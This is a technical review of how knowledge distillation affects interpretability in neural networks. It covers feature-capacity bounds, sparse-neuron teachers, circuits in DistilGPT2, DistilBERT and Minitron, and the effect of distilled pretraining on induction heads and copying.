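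Sarkar and Deka are wrong to interpret the added constant as a limit of the architecture that extra width can't remove. The widest student has the same shape as the teacher, so it would match the teacher perfectly if it had the teacher's weights. Its loss of 0.586 must therefore come from training, which covered about 490 million tokens, little more than one per parameter. Training probably accounts for some of the narrower students' loss too, since the narrowest one's loss fell by another 2.8% when the researchers trained it for a third longer.

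The power law also contradicts a fixed limit near 0.6, because its constant term is only 0.13. For a student of width 2,048, it predicts a loss of about 0.45, while the rescaled formula predicts about 0.62. The narrow students also have smaller hidden layers and far fewer parameters (18 million, compared with 405 million for the widest), so the experiment can't show whether lost features or a general lack of capacity caused their higher loss.

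Before the Pythia experiment, Sarkar and Deka tested the formula on small artificial networks with 10, 20 or 40 known features. Predicted and observed losses had a correlation of 0.93. The paper gives a "MAPE" of 93.9%, which is probably a mislabeled accuracy, since the abstract reports a median accuracy above 93%. MAPE normally stands for mean absolute percentage error, and an error that large would mean that the predictions were off by almost the full size of the true values. The paper also reports 100% accuracy at the highest sparsity, 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at that sparsity the formula predicts zero loss for every student with 10 or 20 features, and with 40 features it predicts a loss above zero only for students of width 1.

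Sarkar and Deka also describe the formula inconsistently, which is harder to explain as a slip. They state it as a lower bound on the loss, but later call it an upper bound and write that it overestimates the losses. If students do better than a lower bound allows, at least one of the assumptions is false. The Pythia figures contain a small example. By the formula, a network of width 1,024 can hold 27,568 features, but the SAE found 28,665 in the teacher, which has that width.

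The paper also gives two different counts of active SAE entries at layer 8, about 7,400 in the text and 234.9 in a table. With 234.9, the critical width is 1,147, close to the value at layer 12. With 7,400, it would be about 10,600. This discrepancy doesn't affect the main predictions, which use layer 12, but it does affect the claim that all three tested layers give similar results. The formula also fails when features are common. It has no finite value for features that are always active, although the paper lists its value there as 1.

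Counting a network's features with an SAE is risky. This SAE had only 32,768 entries, so it couldn't have found many more than 28,665 features, however many the model had. SAEs can also miss most of the true features, as they did on the artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Broad concepts in the narrow student

Sarkar and Deka then tested whether the students still represented six broad properties of a text. They averaged each text's activations at layer 12 and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognize each property:

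| Property | Teacher | Width 1,024 | Width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a question | 74.0% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| Is in French | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Contains code | 84.0% | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| Is about sports | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.1% |
| Is a legal text | 97.8% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Is a medical text | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.1% |

The narrowest student did almost as well as the teacher, and slightly better on code and questions. Sarkar and Deka conclude that compression removes thousands of fine details but keeps broad concepts, because many separate features support each concept.

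This is plausible, but the probes test only the part about broad concepts. Most of these properties are easy to recognize from a text's vocabulary, and averaged activations would probably carry a lot of information about vocabulary even in an untrained network. A stronger test would be to look for individual SAE features in each student and check whether they disappear in the predicted order, but Sarkar and Deka leave this to future work. Their experiments also include no students trained without a teacher, so the results can't show whether soft targets change which features a narrow network keeps.

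### A language model with readable neurons

The effect of compression on single neurons is easier to see when the teacher's neurons are easy to understand. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built such a teacher, a five-layer model that learned to write simple children's stories. Its MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, have 8,192 neurons each. The model keeps only the eight largest activations in each of these layers at each position and sets the rest to zero, which forces each neuron to specialize.

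They measured AutoInterp scores for 100 random neurons in this model and in three dense models, which have no limit on the number of active neurons:

| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
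| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model's advantage is larger than it looks, because it scored 0.37 above the chance level of 0.5, while the dense model with the same loss scored only 0.11 above it. However, the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons to match the dense model's performance.

All four models learned from plain text, so the table shows how width affects neurons when there is no teacher. Going from 256 to 8,192 neurons raised the dense models' score by 0.10. Limiting the number of active neurons raised it by another 0.20 at the same width, so a shortage of neurons can't be the only reason they are hard to interpret. According to Shi and colleagues, random starting weights can also cause several features to end up on the same neuron, even in a layer with enough neurons for all of them.

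The sparse model's score might be less meaningful if rarely active neurons are easy to describe whatever they do, and Korznikov and colleagues didn't score an untrained sparse model to check. But they did show that the model's predictions depend on small sets of these neurons. Given a story about a hungry boy who "went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability when all but 11 MLP neurons were set to zero, and the probability fell to a fifth when only those 11 were set to zero. Across 16 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to keep 95%, although one prompt needed 49 and 50 weren't enough for another. These sets don't include attention heads, so the complete mechanisms are bigger.

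Even these neurons are easiest to read when they are strongly active. One in the fourth layer responds most to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". At a tenth of its maximum activation, it responds to ordinary words such as "that" and "it". Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the strongest activations of neurons in an ordinary language model were about as interpretable as the features of a transcoder. The neurons did clearly worse when the test included weaker activations. A neuron's score therefore depends partly on which activations the researcher samples, so a comparison between a student and a control needs the same sampling for both.

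The sparse model also allows a direct test of SAEs, because its layers add up a few known directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE with the right numbers of total directions and directions active at once. On average, the SAE direction closest to each true direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with it. This is another reason to doubt the feature counts behind the bound for Pythia.

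### One sparse layer distilled into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues then used the third of the five layers as a teacher and trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The student was therefore trained on the layer's internal outputs, not on soft targets. Its error was 7.8% of the variance of the teacher layer's outputs. The researchers call this a faithful approximation, but they don't report how well the full model predicts text with the student layer in place.

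To see which student neurons corresponded to each teacher neuron, the researchers measured how active each student neuron was, on average, when a given teacher neuron was active. They scaled these averages to sum to 1, then repeated the process with the teacher and student swapped. For a typical teacher neuron, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total, while for a typical student neuron, it took about 150 teacher neurons.

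One student neuron shows what such a mixture looks like. The four teacher neurons with the most influence on it respond to different words and favour different continuations:

- "own", followed by parts of the body
- "they", followed by verbs
- "together", followed by "again" or "in"
- "upon", followed by expressions of time

No short description would cover all four. Korznikov and colleagues don't say how they chose this neuron, so it may be a particularly clear case.

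They see the contrast between 20 and 150 as a sign of superposition, but it follows almost entirely from the sizes of the two layers. If each of 8,192 teacher neurons is linked to 20 student neurons, there are about 164,000 links, or 160 for each of the 1,024 student neurons. The two figures are also nearly the same share of their layers, since 20 is 2.0% of 1,024 and 150 is 1.8% of 8,192. The small size of both shares is more informative, because if the activity were spread evenly, reaching 80% of it would take 80% of the neurons. Each student neuron therefore mixes many teacher neurons, but only a small fraction of the teacher's layer.

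The 150 may also include related concepts. Teacher neurons that were often active together had more similar patterns of student activity than teacher neurons that were rarely active together. The average distance between patterns was about 0.29 for the first group and 0.44 for the second, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the student merges features that occur together. But some of this similarity is automatic, because if two teacher neurons are active on the same words, averaging the student's activity over those words gives similar results for both.

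The weights provide evidence that doesn't have this problem. Each neuron has input weights, which determine what activates it, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the model's activations. For each student neuron, the researchers averaged the weights of all the teacher neurons, counting those most closely associated with it more heavily. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student neuron's real weights. Shuffling the associations reduced the similarity to about 0.15. Because the student was trained only to match outputs, this is good evidence that its neurons combine the teacher's. But a cosine of 0.60 means that the average accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the student's weights, so it is misleading to conclude, as Korznikov and colleagues do, that a student neuron's weights are simply a combination of the teacher's.

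### Separating the teacher from the compression

The dense student has an eighth as many neurons as its sparse teacher and, unlike the teacher, has no limit on how many can be active at once. Among the models trained on plain text, removing that limit lowered AutoInterp scores more than reducing the width did, so the lack of a limit may account for much of the mixing in the student. Distilling the layer into a dense one with 8,192 neurons, and separately into a sparse one with 1,024, would separate the two effects.

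Neither experiment shows that learning from a teacher makes neurons harder to read. The formula for $g(\alpha)$ doesn't depend on the training signal, so a network of width 128 trained on plain text would have the same limit as the student. The dense models trained on stories also had low scores, and they had no teacher. The more useful question is whether a narrow network's neurons are more or less crowded when it learns from a teacher than when it trains without one.

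Korznikov and colleagues come close to measuring this. Their dense model has 1,024 neurons per layer, the same number as the distilled layer, and was trained without a teacher, so its AutoInterp score of 0.605 could serve as a control. But they don't report a score for the distilled layer in the paper or its appendices. Even with that score, the comparison would be imperfect, because the 0.605 comes from a model whose layers are all dense, while the student imitates one layer of a sparse model. A better control would be a new dense layer with 1,024 neurons, placed in the sparse model and trained to predict text while the rest of the model stays fixed.

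The existing sample sizes would also be too small to detect a modest effect. With 100 neurons from each network, a difference in AutoInterp scores would have to be about 0.07 to be clearly more than sampling noise. Scoring all 1,024 neurons in both layers would lower that threshold to about 0.02. Researchers would also need to repeat the training with several random seeds, since all the models in the study started from the same one.

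## Circuits in language models distilled to fewer layers

Developers can also make a student smaller than its teacher by giving it fewer layers. Each layer keeps its full width, so features needn't be more crowded, but the network has fewer steps to compute an answer. Researchers who traced circuits in such students found that single components usually matter more than in the teacher, which could make the circuits shorter and easier to describe. But the average importance of components rises automatically when there are fewer of them. Much of the student's structure also seems to come from layers copied from the teacher before distillation.

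### Layers copied from the teacher

DistilGPT2 has half as many layers as GPT-2, but they have the same width, and each still contains 12 attention heads and an MLP. The model card, Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2*, gives a perplexity of 21.1 for the student and 16.3 for GPT-2 after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

According to the card, the training procedure was similar to that of DistilBERT, a six-layer student of the language model BERT. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) started the student from half of the teacher's layers instead of random weights, then trained it on soft targets, on the ordinary task of predicting missing words, and on a term that aligns its internal activations with the teacher's. Starting from random weights lowered the student's average score on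 a set of language tests by 3.69 points, more than removing any single part of the loss did. Removing the soft targets lowered the score by 2.96 points, removing the alignment term by 1.46, and removing the word-prediction task by 0.31.

Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models*, list the layers that DistilBERT's developers copied. If Hugging Face used the same pattern for DistilGPT2, its layers started as follows, counting from 0:

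| Student layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer it started from | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

### A circuit for continuing a number sequence

Haskins and Adams gave GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 text with rising numbers, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The score is the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. GPT-2 scored 6.12, which means it gave the correct number about 455 times the probability of the last number. DistilGPT2 scored 3.75, which corresponds to a ratio of about 43.

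To find each model's circuit, the researchers ablated attention heads and MLPs layer by layer, replacing their activations with averages from prompts with scrambled numbers. They kept the components whose ablation lowered the model's score by at least 20%. With everything else ablated, the circuits preserved 81% of GPT-2's score and 80% of DistilGPT2's. Ablating only the circuit pushed both scores below zero.

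The 20% threshold seems to limit the total loss, because GPT-2's circuit preserved about 92% of the score at a threshold of 10% and 71% at 30%. The two circuits are about equally faithful, which makes them fairly comparable. However, this analysis used 100 prompts of a single type, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that the circuits researchers find depend strongly on the dataset they choose.

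Haskins and Adams then worked out what the most important heads do, mainly from which tokens they attend to. These are the heads and the effects of ablating them:

| Role | GPT-2 head | DistilGPT2 head | Effect in GPT-2 | Effect in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect repeated items | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | −28% | – |
| Detect numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | −33% | −88% |
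| Move numbers to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | −42% | −73% |
| Find the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | −35% | −78% |

The student's effects add up to more than 100% because the heads form a chain. If no head detects the numbers, the next head has nothing useful to move.

The percentages exaggerate the difference between the models because the student starts from a lower score. Ablating the number detector lowers GPT-2's score by about 2.0 logits and the student's by 3.3. The drops are 2.5 and 2.7 for the head that moves numbers, and 2.1 and 2.9 for the head that finds the next number. The student still depends more on each head, but only slightly more on the one that moves numbers.

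Haskins and Adams measured to what extent the activations of different MLPs vary along similar directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The student's layer-4 MLP resembled the MLPs in layers 9 (0.63) and 10 (0.69) of the teacher, GPT-2, which help produce the next number. They conclude that the student merged the two. But if the two teacher MLPs resemble each other, a student MLP that copied only one of them would look similar to both. Comparing the teacher's MLPs with each other would show how much of the similarity can be explained without a merger.

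GPT-2's layer-8 MLP slightly favours repeating the last number, and ablating it raised the score by 0.146. The student had no close match for this MLP, which Haskins and Adams see as a sign that distillation filters out unhelpful behaviour.

### Inherited heads and missing layers

The copied layers explain most of these findings more simply. All three matched student heads are in the layers where copying would put them, and they have the same head numbers as in GPT-2. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the chance that three unrelated heads would all have the same numbers as their GPT-2 matches is $1/12^3$, or one in 1,728. This is strong evidence that DistilGPT2 was initialized with the same copying pattern as DistilBERT and inherited these heads from GPT-2.

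The two GPT-2 components without a match are in layers 1 and 8, which the pattern leaves out. If the student started with only the layers in the pattern, it never had the layer-8 MLP, so distillation didn't remove that MLP's unhelpful behaviour. The supposed merger involves layer 9, which the pattern includes, and layer 10, which it leaves out. The student's MLP may have taken over some of the missing layer's work without combining two MLPs that were both there at the start.

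Training seems to have concentrated number detection in one head, which copying alone doesn't explain. In GPT-2, head 10 in layer 4 also helps detect numbers and is probably a backup for head 4. The student should have started with copies of both, but after training only head 4 had a large effect in the corresponding layer.

The head that finds the next number also became more specialized. Haskins and Adams checked which five tokens its output favoured most. In GPT-2, these included the correct next number for 87% of prompts and the last number given for 59%. In the student, the figures were 97% and 4%. The student's head is easier to label because it promotes the next number and rarely promotes the last number given.

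This is the study's best evidence that a component became easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that soft targets were responsible. GPT-2 has two layers after this head that could correct its output, while the student has only one. Removing half the layers and then training further on plain text might also have produced a cleaner head.

### BERT and Llama

Important heads also had larger effects in DistilBERT than in its teacher, BERT. Ablating the number detector head lowered BERT's score by 7% and DistilBERT's by 100%, while ablating the number mover head lowered them by 11% and 44%. But the matched heads don't follow the copying pattern, so inheritance explains this pair less well.

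DistilBERT's number detector is also harder to describe. It attends from each number only to the previous one and seems to track nearby words as well, whereas BERT's attends to all the earlier numbers. Components with similar activations can differ in importance. The last MLPs of the two models had an activation similarity of 0.93, but ablating them lowered BERT's score by 77% and DistilBERT's by only 5%, the opposite of the usual pattern in importance.

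The largest pair is Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, and its 16-layer student Minitron. Minitron's developers removed half the layers, choosing which to keep by their effect on a common-sense reasoning test, and then distilled the model on 94 billion tokens. Minitron did slightly better than its teacher on number sequences, scoring 4.87 against 4.18. Haskins and Adams ablated every component separately but didn't trace the full circuits.

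In this pair, the student has fewer components in total but at least as many that matter individually, although they describe students in general as relying more strongly on fewer components. Eight components in Minitron, the student, each lowered the score by at least 20%, compared with two in Llama, the teacher. With a cutoff of 10%, their percentages imply 12 components in the student and 10 in the teacher. On short factual questions, about 10 components in the student and seven in the teacher passed the 10% cutoff.

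### Why the average effect rises

Haskins and Adams also average the effect of ablating each component and conclude that students are less robust. This comparison favours larger networks even when the mechanism is identical. GPT-2 has 156 components (144 heads and 12 MLPs), and DistilGPT2 has 78. Suppose that in both models, ablating any one of three heads removes 100% of the score, and ablating any other component has no effect. The average effect is then 300/156, or 1.9%, in GPT-2 and 300/78, or 3.8%, in DistilGPT2, twice as large even though the circuit is the same.

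All three students have half as many components as their teachers, so a doubling is the natural baseline:

| Pair | Average effect in teacher | Average effect in student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 3.06% | 12.24% | 4.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.26% | 16.89% | 2.7 |
| Llama and Minitron | 0.84% | 2.20% | 2.6 |

The ratios are all above 2, so the number of components doesn't explain the whole increase. In the GPT-2 pair, the student's lower score explains some of the rest. On the 384 prompts behind these averages, the teacher scored about 6.12 and the student about 3.92, so the same loss in logits is 1.56 times as large a percentage for the student. Together, the two factors would give a ratio of 3.1, which leaves an increase of about 28% unexplained.

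Minitron's score is higher than its teacher's, so percentages understate its increase. In logits, its average effect is about 3.1 times Llama's, or 53% more than expected from the number of components. The logit comparison may be the better evidence that students have fewer backups, but it doesn't separate the effect of soft targets from that of removing layers.

DistilBERT's average is hard to interpret because its score on the larger set of prompts works out at about −0.17, meaning that it already ranks the wrong number above the right one. A percentage drop from a negative score is little evidence of which components the model needs to do the task.

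Haskins and Adams also link greater compression to lower robustness, but the three pairs don't show this trend. The Llama pair has the greatest compression, with about 50% of parameters removed, and the smallest rise in average effect, 1.4 percentage points. The GPT-2 pair has the least compression, with 34% removed, and a rise of 9.2 points.

### One circuit that fails and one that survives

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka compare GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 on two tasks with well-known circuits. One is indirect object identification, where the model should complete "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". In GPT-2, early heads detect the repeated name, later heads steer attention away from that name, and "name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 copy the other name to the output.

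GPT-2 chose the correct name in 94.8% of prompts. DistilGPT2 did so in 35.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it tends to choose the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may choose whichever name appears more often, but they didn't test this. They searched the 20 DistilGPT2 components with the largest direct effects on the answer and found no head that selectively attends to the correct name.

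In the greater-than task, the model must complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. GPT-2 gave valid endings a total probability of 0.855, and the student gave them 0.750. GPT-2's comparison head is in layer 9, and the student had a closely matching head in layer 4. The two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student moved this mechanism into an earlier layer. However, Haskins and Adams identified the same two heads as finding the next number, and the student's head probably started as a copy of GPT-2's. Distillation preserved the head but probably didn't have to move it.

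The overlap also shows how much a head's label can depend on the task. The same head looks like a successor head on number sequences and a comparison head on years. "Promotes numbers above the one it attends to" might describe both behaviors, but neither study tests this.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its critical computations fit within the student's depth. They treat GPT-2's heads in layers 6 to 11 as absent from the student because the student's layers are numbered 0 to 5. But given the copying pattern, 15 of the 26 name-task heads they list would have been in the student at the start, including three of the five name movers. Two of those name movers were in layer 9, as was the comparison head that survived, so depth alone can't explain the different outcomes. The name task may be more fragile because it needs several kinds of head to work together, and removing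 the layers between them could have disrupted their communication.

The same assumption about layer numbers weakens one of Faumi and Sumanathilaka's causal tests. They took seven name-task heads from GPT-2's first six layers and tested the student heads with the same layer and head numbers. Under the copying pattern, only the two heads in layer 0 keep their layer number. For example, GPT-2's layer 4, head 11 attends to the previous token. Haskins and Adams found an almost identical attention pattern in the student's layer 2, head 11, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the student's layer 4, head 11. Small effects in the other five student heads are therefore weak evidence that the student lost the functions of the GPT-2 heads.

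Haskins and Adams also found a loose match for a name mover in the student's layer 5, head 2. Its attention pattern is similar to a GPT-2 name mover's, but it attends much less to the correct name. This head was probably initialized from GPT-2's layer 11, head 2, which is on Faumi and Sumanathilaka's list of name movers. The student may still have remnants of the mechanism, but they don't work well enough to solve the task.

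The copying pattern doesn't explain one result. On the greater-than task, GPT-2's layer 1, head 5 restored 56% of the gap between corrupted and normal prompts, and the student head with the same layer and head numbers restored 47%. But Haskins and Adams found no counterpart to that GPT-2 head, and the student's head should have started from GPT-2's layer 2. Testing all the early heads would show whether this one is special or many have a similar effect.

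The published name circuit is also an imperfect standard. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that it sometimes behaves differently from the full GPT-2, even on ordinary prompts. The student's low accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than its lack of matching heads.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also compared representations across layers. The student's last layer, layer 5, was much more similar to GPT-2's last layer than to GPT-2's layer 5. They see this as evidence that the student compresses the teacher's computation instead of leaving out its later steps. However, the student's last layer probably started as a copy of GPT-2's last layer, which would produce the same result.

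They then applied SAEs trained on GPT-2 to both models. In the middle and last layers, the correlation between a feature's activations in the two models averaged about 0.53. But it was only 0.34 in layer 0, where the representations were almost identical by other measures, so a low value needn't mean that the student lost features. An SAE trained on GPT-2 also can't identify features that only the student has. To tell which model's features are easier to interpret, one would need to train an SAE on each.

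### A high alignment score on a failed task

Tracing circuits by hand takes a lot of work, so Haskins and Adams proposed a metric for how closely a student follows its teacher's mechanism. It has three steps:

1. Ablate each component and measure how much the score drops. Divide by the largest drop in that model to get an influence $I$ between 0 and 1.
2. Match each teacher component to the student component of the same type with the most similar activations, and record the similarity $S$. Several teacher components can have the same match.
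3. Average the similarity over all the matched pairs, reducing it when the two components differ in influence.

As a formula, the alignment score is

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} S_k\,\bigl(1-|I_k-J_k|\bigr),$$

where $n$ is the number of teacher components, $S_k$ is the similarity between the $k$-th one and its match in the student, and $I_k$ and $J_k$ are the influences of the teacher component and its match.

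For GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, the score was 0.945 on number sequences and 0.918 on the name task. The second figure sounds like good alignment, but the student fails that task. The paper's table gives the average of the two models' logit differences, 1.3129, and the gap between them, 3.6974. The student's logit difference is therefore

$$1.3129-\frac{3.6974}{2}\approx -0.54.$$

On average, the student gives the wrong name about 1.7 times the probability of the correct one. For sequences of number words, such as "four, five, six", the student's logit difference is −1.68 and the teacher's is 3.85. The alignment score for number words is 0.940, almost the same as for digits, which the student handles correctly.

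Haskins and Adams correctly argue that two models can perform similarly while working differently inside. But their metric can stay high even when the student no longer has a working mechanism, because it gives every teacher component equal weight. Suppose that six of GPT-2's 156 components perform the task and none has a usable match in the student, so they contribute zero to the score. If the other 150 have almost no influence in either model but a similarity of 0.95, the score is still $150\times0.95/156$, or 0.91. Weighting each pair by its influence on the task would reduce this problem.

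Dividing by the largest drop in each model also hides the absolute size of the effects. A component that barely affects a failing student can still get an influence of 1 if all the others affect the student even less.

The absolute scores are also unstable. In a separate check with 100 prompts, the same pair scored 0.865 on number sequences instead of 0.945, a difference three times the gap between the number and name tasks in the main results. GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.765, so two models can score fairly high even when neither was distilled from the other.

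### Shorter circuits and merged roles

A student with fewer backup components could be easier to study. If two heads can do the same job, ablating one may have little effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. In DistilGPT2, ablating a single head often has a large, clear effect. A researcher might also need to explain fewer components to understand how the student does a task.

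The evidence for shorter circuits is incomplete, though. Haskins and Adams write that the student's circuit diagram for number sequences is much smaller, but they don't report its size. In their threshold tests, they found circuits with 28 to 30 components, including 10 or 11 MLPs. These must come from GPT-2, since DistilGPT2 has only six MLPs. They make up 18–19% of GPT-2's components. A circuit with about the same share of DistilGPT2's components would have 14 or 15, so it would be shorter to describe but no more concentrated than the teacher's.

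Merging teacher components would make the student harder to interpret. If one MLP performs the functions of two, its activations may depend on several conditions, which a researcher has to separate before labeling it. DistilBERT's number detector is a plausible example of such mixing, but the next-number head in DistilGPT2 became more specialized. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that distilled components are either more specialized or more mixed.

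The student may also be simpler partly because it can do less. A model without a working circuit for the name task leaves researchers less to explain, but only because it can't do the task. A fair comparison of circuit sizes should therefore use tasks that both networks can do.

### The missing control

Neither study includes a six-layer model trained without a teacher. Li and colleagues trained models close to the control that would separate the effect of soft targets from the effect of copying layers. They copied six layers from GPT-2 and continued training on plain text without the teacher's probabilities. In one version, they copied the layers in the pattern they describe for DistilBERT.

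This model had a perplexity of 44.5 on Wikipedia articles without fine-tuning, compared with 45.3 for DistilGPT2. After fine-tuning, its perplexity was slightly worse than DistilGPT2's, at 22.3 against 21.1. The two models have the same architecture, probably the same starting weights, and similar performance. Li and colleagues didn't examine either model's circuits.

Tracing the number circuit in both DistilGPT2 and the plain-text model would show whether soft targets make the circuit smaller or its heads more specialized. If the plain-text model also lost the backup number detector and developed a cleaner next-number head, removing layers would be enough to explain both changes. If only DistilGPT2 changed, the teacher's signal would be a better explanation, though DistilGPT2 may also have learned from the teacher's internal activations as well as its soft targets.

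Training a six-layer model from random weights would also show what copying weights contributes. The model might develop equally simple circuits with different heads, or need more components to reach the same performance. Testing all three models on the name task would also be useful. If they all failed, soft targets probably would not have caused the collapse, and a student might need training aimed directly at the name-task circuit to keep it.

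## Language models pretrained on a teacher's token probabilities

DistilGPT2's copied layers make it hard to tell what its teacher's probabilities changed. Pretraining two language models from random weights on the same text, only one of them with a teacher, avoids this problem. Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) did this in *Distilled Pretraining* and found that the distilled model was better on most benchmarks but worse at some tasks that involve copying from the prompt. They conclude that distillation weakens induction heads, one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models. That may be true, but they measured only the models' outputs, and a model's copying ability doesn't reliably show what its heads do.

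### How an induction head copies

Suppose a story introduces someone called Mila Tarn and later mentions "Mila" again. A model that never saw this surname in training can still predict "Tarn" using two attention heads in different layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the steps:

1. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before it. At "Tarn", it records "Mila".
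2. When the model reaches the second "Mila", the later head searches for a position where the recorded token is "Mila", and finds "Tarn".
3. The later head copies "Tarn" to the current position and raises its logit.

The later head is the induction head. It follows the same rule for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test for it by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repetition, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

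Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. In small models, ablating these heads greatly reduced this ability. In large models, the evidence is mainly correlational. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites later work that credits different heads with learning from examples in a prompt.

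### Training on the same trillion tokens

Goyal and colleagues trained a teacher with 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens. They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to the same trillion tokens, with and without the teacher. At the full trillion, the student and the from-scratch control are the same size, and both were trained on all the text used to train the teacher. This removes the data advantage that complicates many of the image studies.

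The student and control aren't matched on compute, because distillation also requires running the teacher on the text. They aren't matched on performance either. In what appears to be this comparison, the student averaged 34.1 across 14 benchmark scores and the control averaged 32.8. But the student's higher average can't explain why it did worse at copying.

The researchers used three kinds of test in which the answer depends on the prompt:

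- questions about a passage
- questions that require finding a few relevant facts in a long text
- questions about a passage that contradicts well-known facts, so that an answer from memory is wrong

Distillation helped less on these tests as the amount of training text grew. At one trillion tokens, the student did worse than the control on the long texts and the contradictory passages, but still better on ordinary questions about a passage. Goyal and colleagues plot these results but don't give the scores, so the size of the loss is hard to tell. Each point is a single trained model, so some of the gap could come from the random seed.

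On SQuAD, where each answer is a span of text from the supplied passage, the distilled model scored 55.3 and the control scored 51.4, so it would be too strong to say that distillation impairs copying in general.

The reason for the trend is also uncertain. Goyal and colleagues think that students trained on less text than their teacher benefited from the teacher's extra data, and that the harm became visible once this advantage was gone. But the students also trained for longer as their amount of text approached the teacher's. Training a teacher and both small models on 125 billion tokens would show whether the harm appears whenever the amounts match or only after long training.

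### More correct answers in sixteen attempts

Distillation had a clearer benefit when the models could try each problem several times. The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. In this experiment, the small models trained on 125 billion tokens, and the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B. These are the percentages for school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programming problems (MBPP):

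| Training | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 16 | MATH, 1 | MATH, 16 | MBPP, 1 | MBPP, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 3.0 | 23.4 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 7.9 | 31.6 |
| Weight on teacher 0.5 | 2.2 | 26.0 | 0.8 | 14.6 | 12.8 | 41.0 |
| Weight on teacher 0.9 | 3.1 | 27.0 | 1.6 | 17.4 | 13.6 | 40.9 |
| No teacher, twice the text | 4.4 | 27.0 | 2.4 | 16.3 | 11.9 | 39.6 |

With 16 attempts per problem, the student trained with the higher weight on the teacher matched or beat a model trained on twice as much text. With one attempt on GSM8K, it did no better than the ordinary control, so its answers must have been more varied. On MBPP, distillation also helped with one attempt, so greater variety explains only part of the gain with 16.

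Llama-3.1-8B was trained on much more text than the small models. The benefit was smaller when the teacher and both small models were trained on the same data. The 16-attempt score rose from 31.9% to 33.6% on GSM8K, from 14.4% to 15.6% on MATH, and from 43.9% to 47.6% on MBPP.

### Tokens with many successors and tokens with one

Goyal and colleagues explain both results with a bigram model, in which the next token depends only on the current one. The model is a table whose rows each list the probability of every possible successor to one token. The more plausible successors a row has, the higher its entropy.

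In a high-entropy row, "office", "gym" and "restaurant" might each follow the row's token a third of the time. If a network trained without a teacher has seen that token three times, followed by "office" twice and "gym" once, its best estimates are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. An accurate teacher provides all three correct probabilities the first time the token appears.

In the general version, a row has $p$ possible successors. A network without a teacher needs at most $p/\epsilon^2$ occurrences of the token to bring the expected sum of the errors in their probabilities down to $\epsilon$. For an error of 0.1, that is 300 occurrences with three successors and 5,000 with 50. A student needs only one occurrence, but it copies the teacher's probabilities, including any mistakes. With enough text, the benefit of an accurate teacher disappears, as it does for linear students.

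When a token has only one possible successor, an accurate teacher's probabilities add no information to the correct label. Copying is one such case. The researchers chose a few "trigger" tokens and gave each a successor that stayed fixed within a sequence but changed between sequences. After a trigger has appeared once, a network can predict its successor with certainty, but only by looking back at what followed the trigger earlier in the sequence.

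An imperfect teacher makes this harder to learn. If the student gives the right successor a probability of 0.60, the gradient on its logit is −0.40 with the correct label, but only −0.30 with a teacher that gives the successor 0.90. The loss is lowest at a probability of 0.90 if the student learns from this teacher alone, and at 0.95 if the labels get equal weight.

To test this, Goyal and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences drawn from a 64-token vocabulary. The students needed fewer examples than networks trained without a teacher to learn high-entropy rows, and learned low-entropy rows about equally well. They were worse at copying after a trigger, even though their teacher had trained on twice as many sequences.

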